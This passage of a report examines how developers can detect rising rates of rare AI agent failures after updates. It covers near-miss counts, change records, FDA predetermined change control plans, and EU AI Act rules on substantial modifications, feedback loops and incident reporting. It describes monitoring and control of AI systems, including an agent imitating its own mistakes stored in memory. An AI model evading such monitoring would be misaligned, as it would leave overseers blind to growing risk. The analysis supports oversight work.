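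This works only if near misses and failures rise together. Policy B, from the earlier comparison, has half as many costs above 10 as policy A but a heavier tail. If an update turned A into B, the weekly count of near misses would fall from 20 to 10 while failures became about 15 times as likely. The risk of failure over a year would rise from 5.1% to 54%, and the alarm would not go off. Counting only costs above 30 would reveal the change slowly, because they would roughly double in frequency but still occur only once every five or six weeks. The developer should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in near misses as well as a rise.

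A record of changes to the agent avoids this delay, since the developer knows about a new tool or a weight update before the agent's first task with it. But if every recorded change triggers a retest, the developer will retest many harmless updates and still miss changes that nobody records. Near misses can reveal some of those unrecorded changes, so the developer needs to track both near misses and recorded changes.

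### Official rules for systems that learn in use

Regulators in the United States and the European Union also distinguish updates that a developer planned in advance from those that need a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports on an earlier version, under which a plan should describe the intended modifications, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely effects.

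*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can make the changes covered by an accepted plan without a new marketing application, though some other changes still require one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. The plan serves the same purpose as the list of permitted updates in policy A's report, and it also gives the method for checking each update.

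The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under *Article 43*, such a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

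The scope of this exception depends on how the provider describes future changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. It interprets the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. Under this reading, a provider who expected failures to grow by 5% a week would have to assess the consequences in advance, and could not just declare that the system would learn.

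CERRE recommends that official guidelines consider changes to the model, tools, prompts, safeguards and human oversight, with numerical thresholds where feasible. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for comparing updates.

Another of CERRE's examples shows why a developer should also record changes to other systems. In a hypothetical hospital, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the alarm thresholds for monitoring them afterwards. A planned update to the first system changes its scores. The second system may then receive scores outside the range in which its developer validated it, and perform worse although nobody has modified it.

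*Article 15* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, separately requires that high-risk systems that keep learning eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could cover an agent that stores its own mistaken decisions in memory and then imitates them. The wording less clearly covers a developer who sees a low tail estimate and gives the agent more freedom, because that loop runs through a human decision. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

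The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the provisions on feedback loops and predetermined changes.

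The Act will apply to most high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if their designs later change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after release.

That monitoring will matter because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute lists death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The list omits near misses, so anyone relying only on reports of serious incidents would detect a change in the rate of a rare failure only after the long delays calculated above. A provider could still include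 near misses in its own monitoring plan.

Companies' own checks can be much faster than these procedures but still be unable to measure very rare failures. Cursor's regression tests would need hundreds of thousands of tasks to have a good chance of showing that a one-in-a-million failure had become ten times as common. A one-in-a-million failure is also too rare for OpenAI's replay method to measure.
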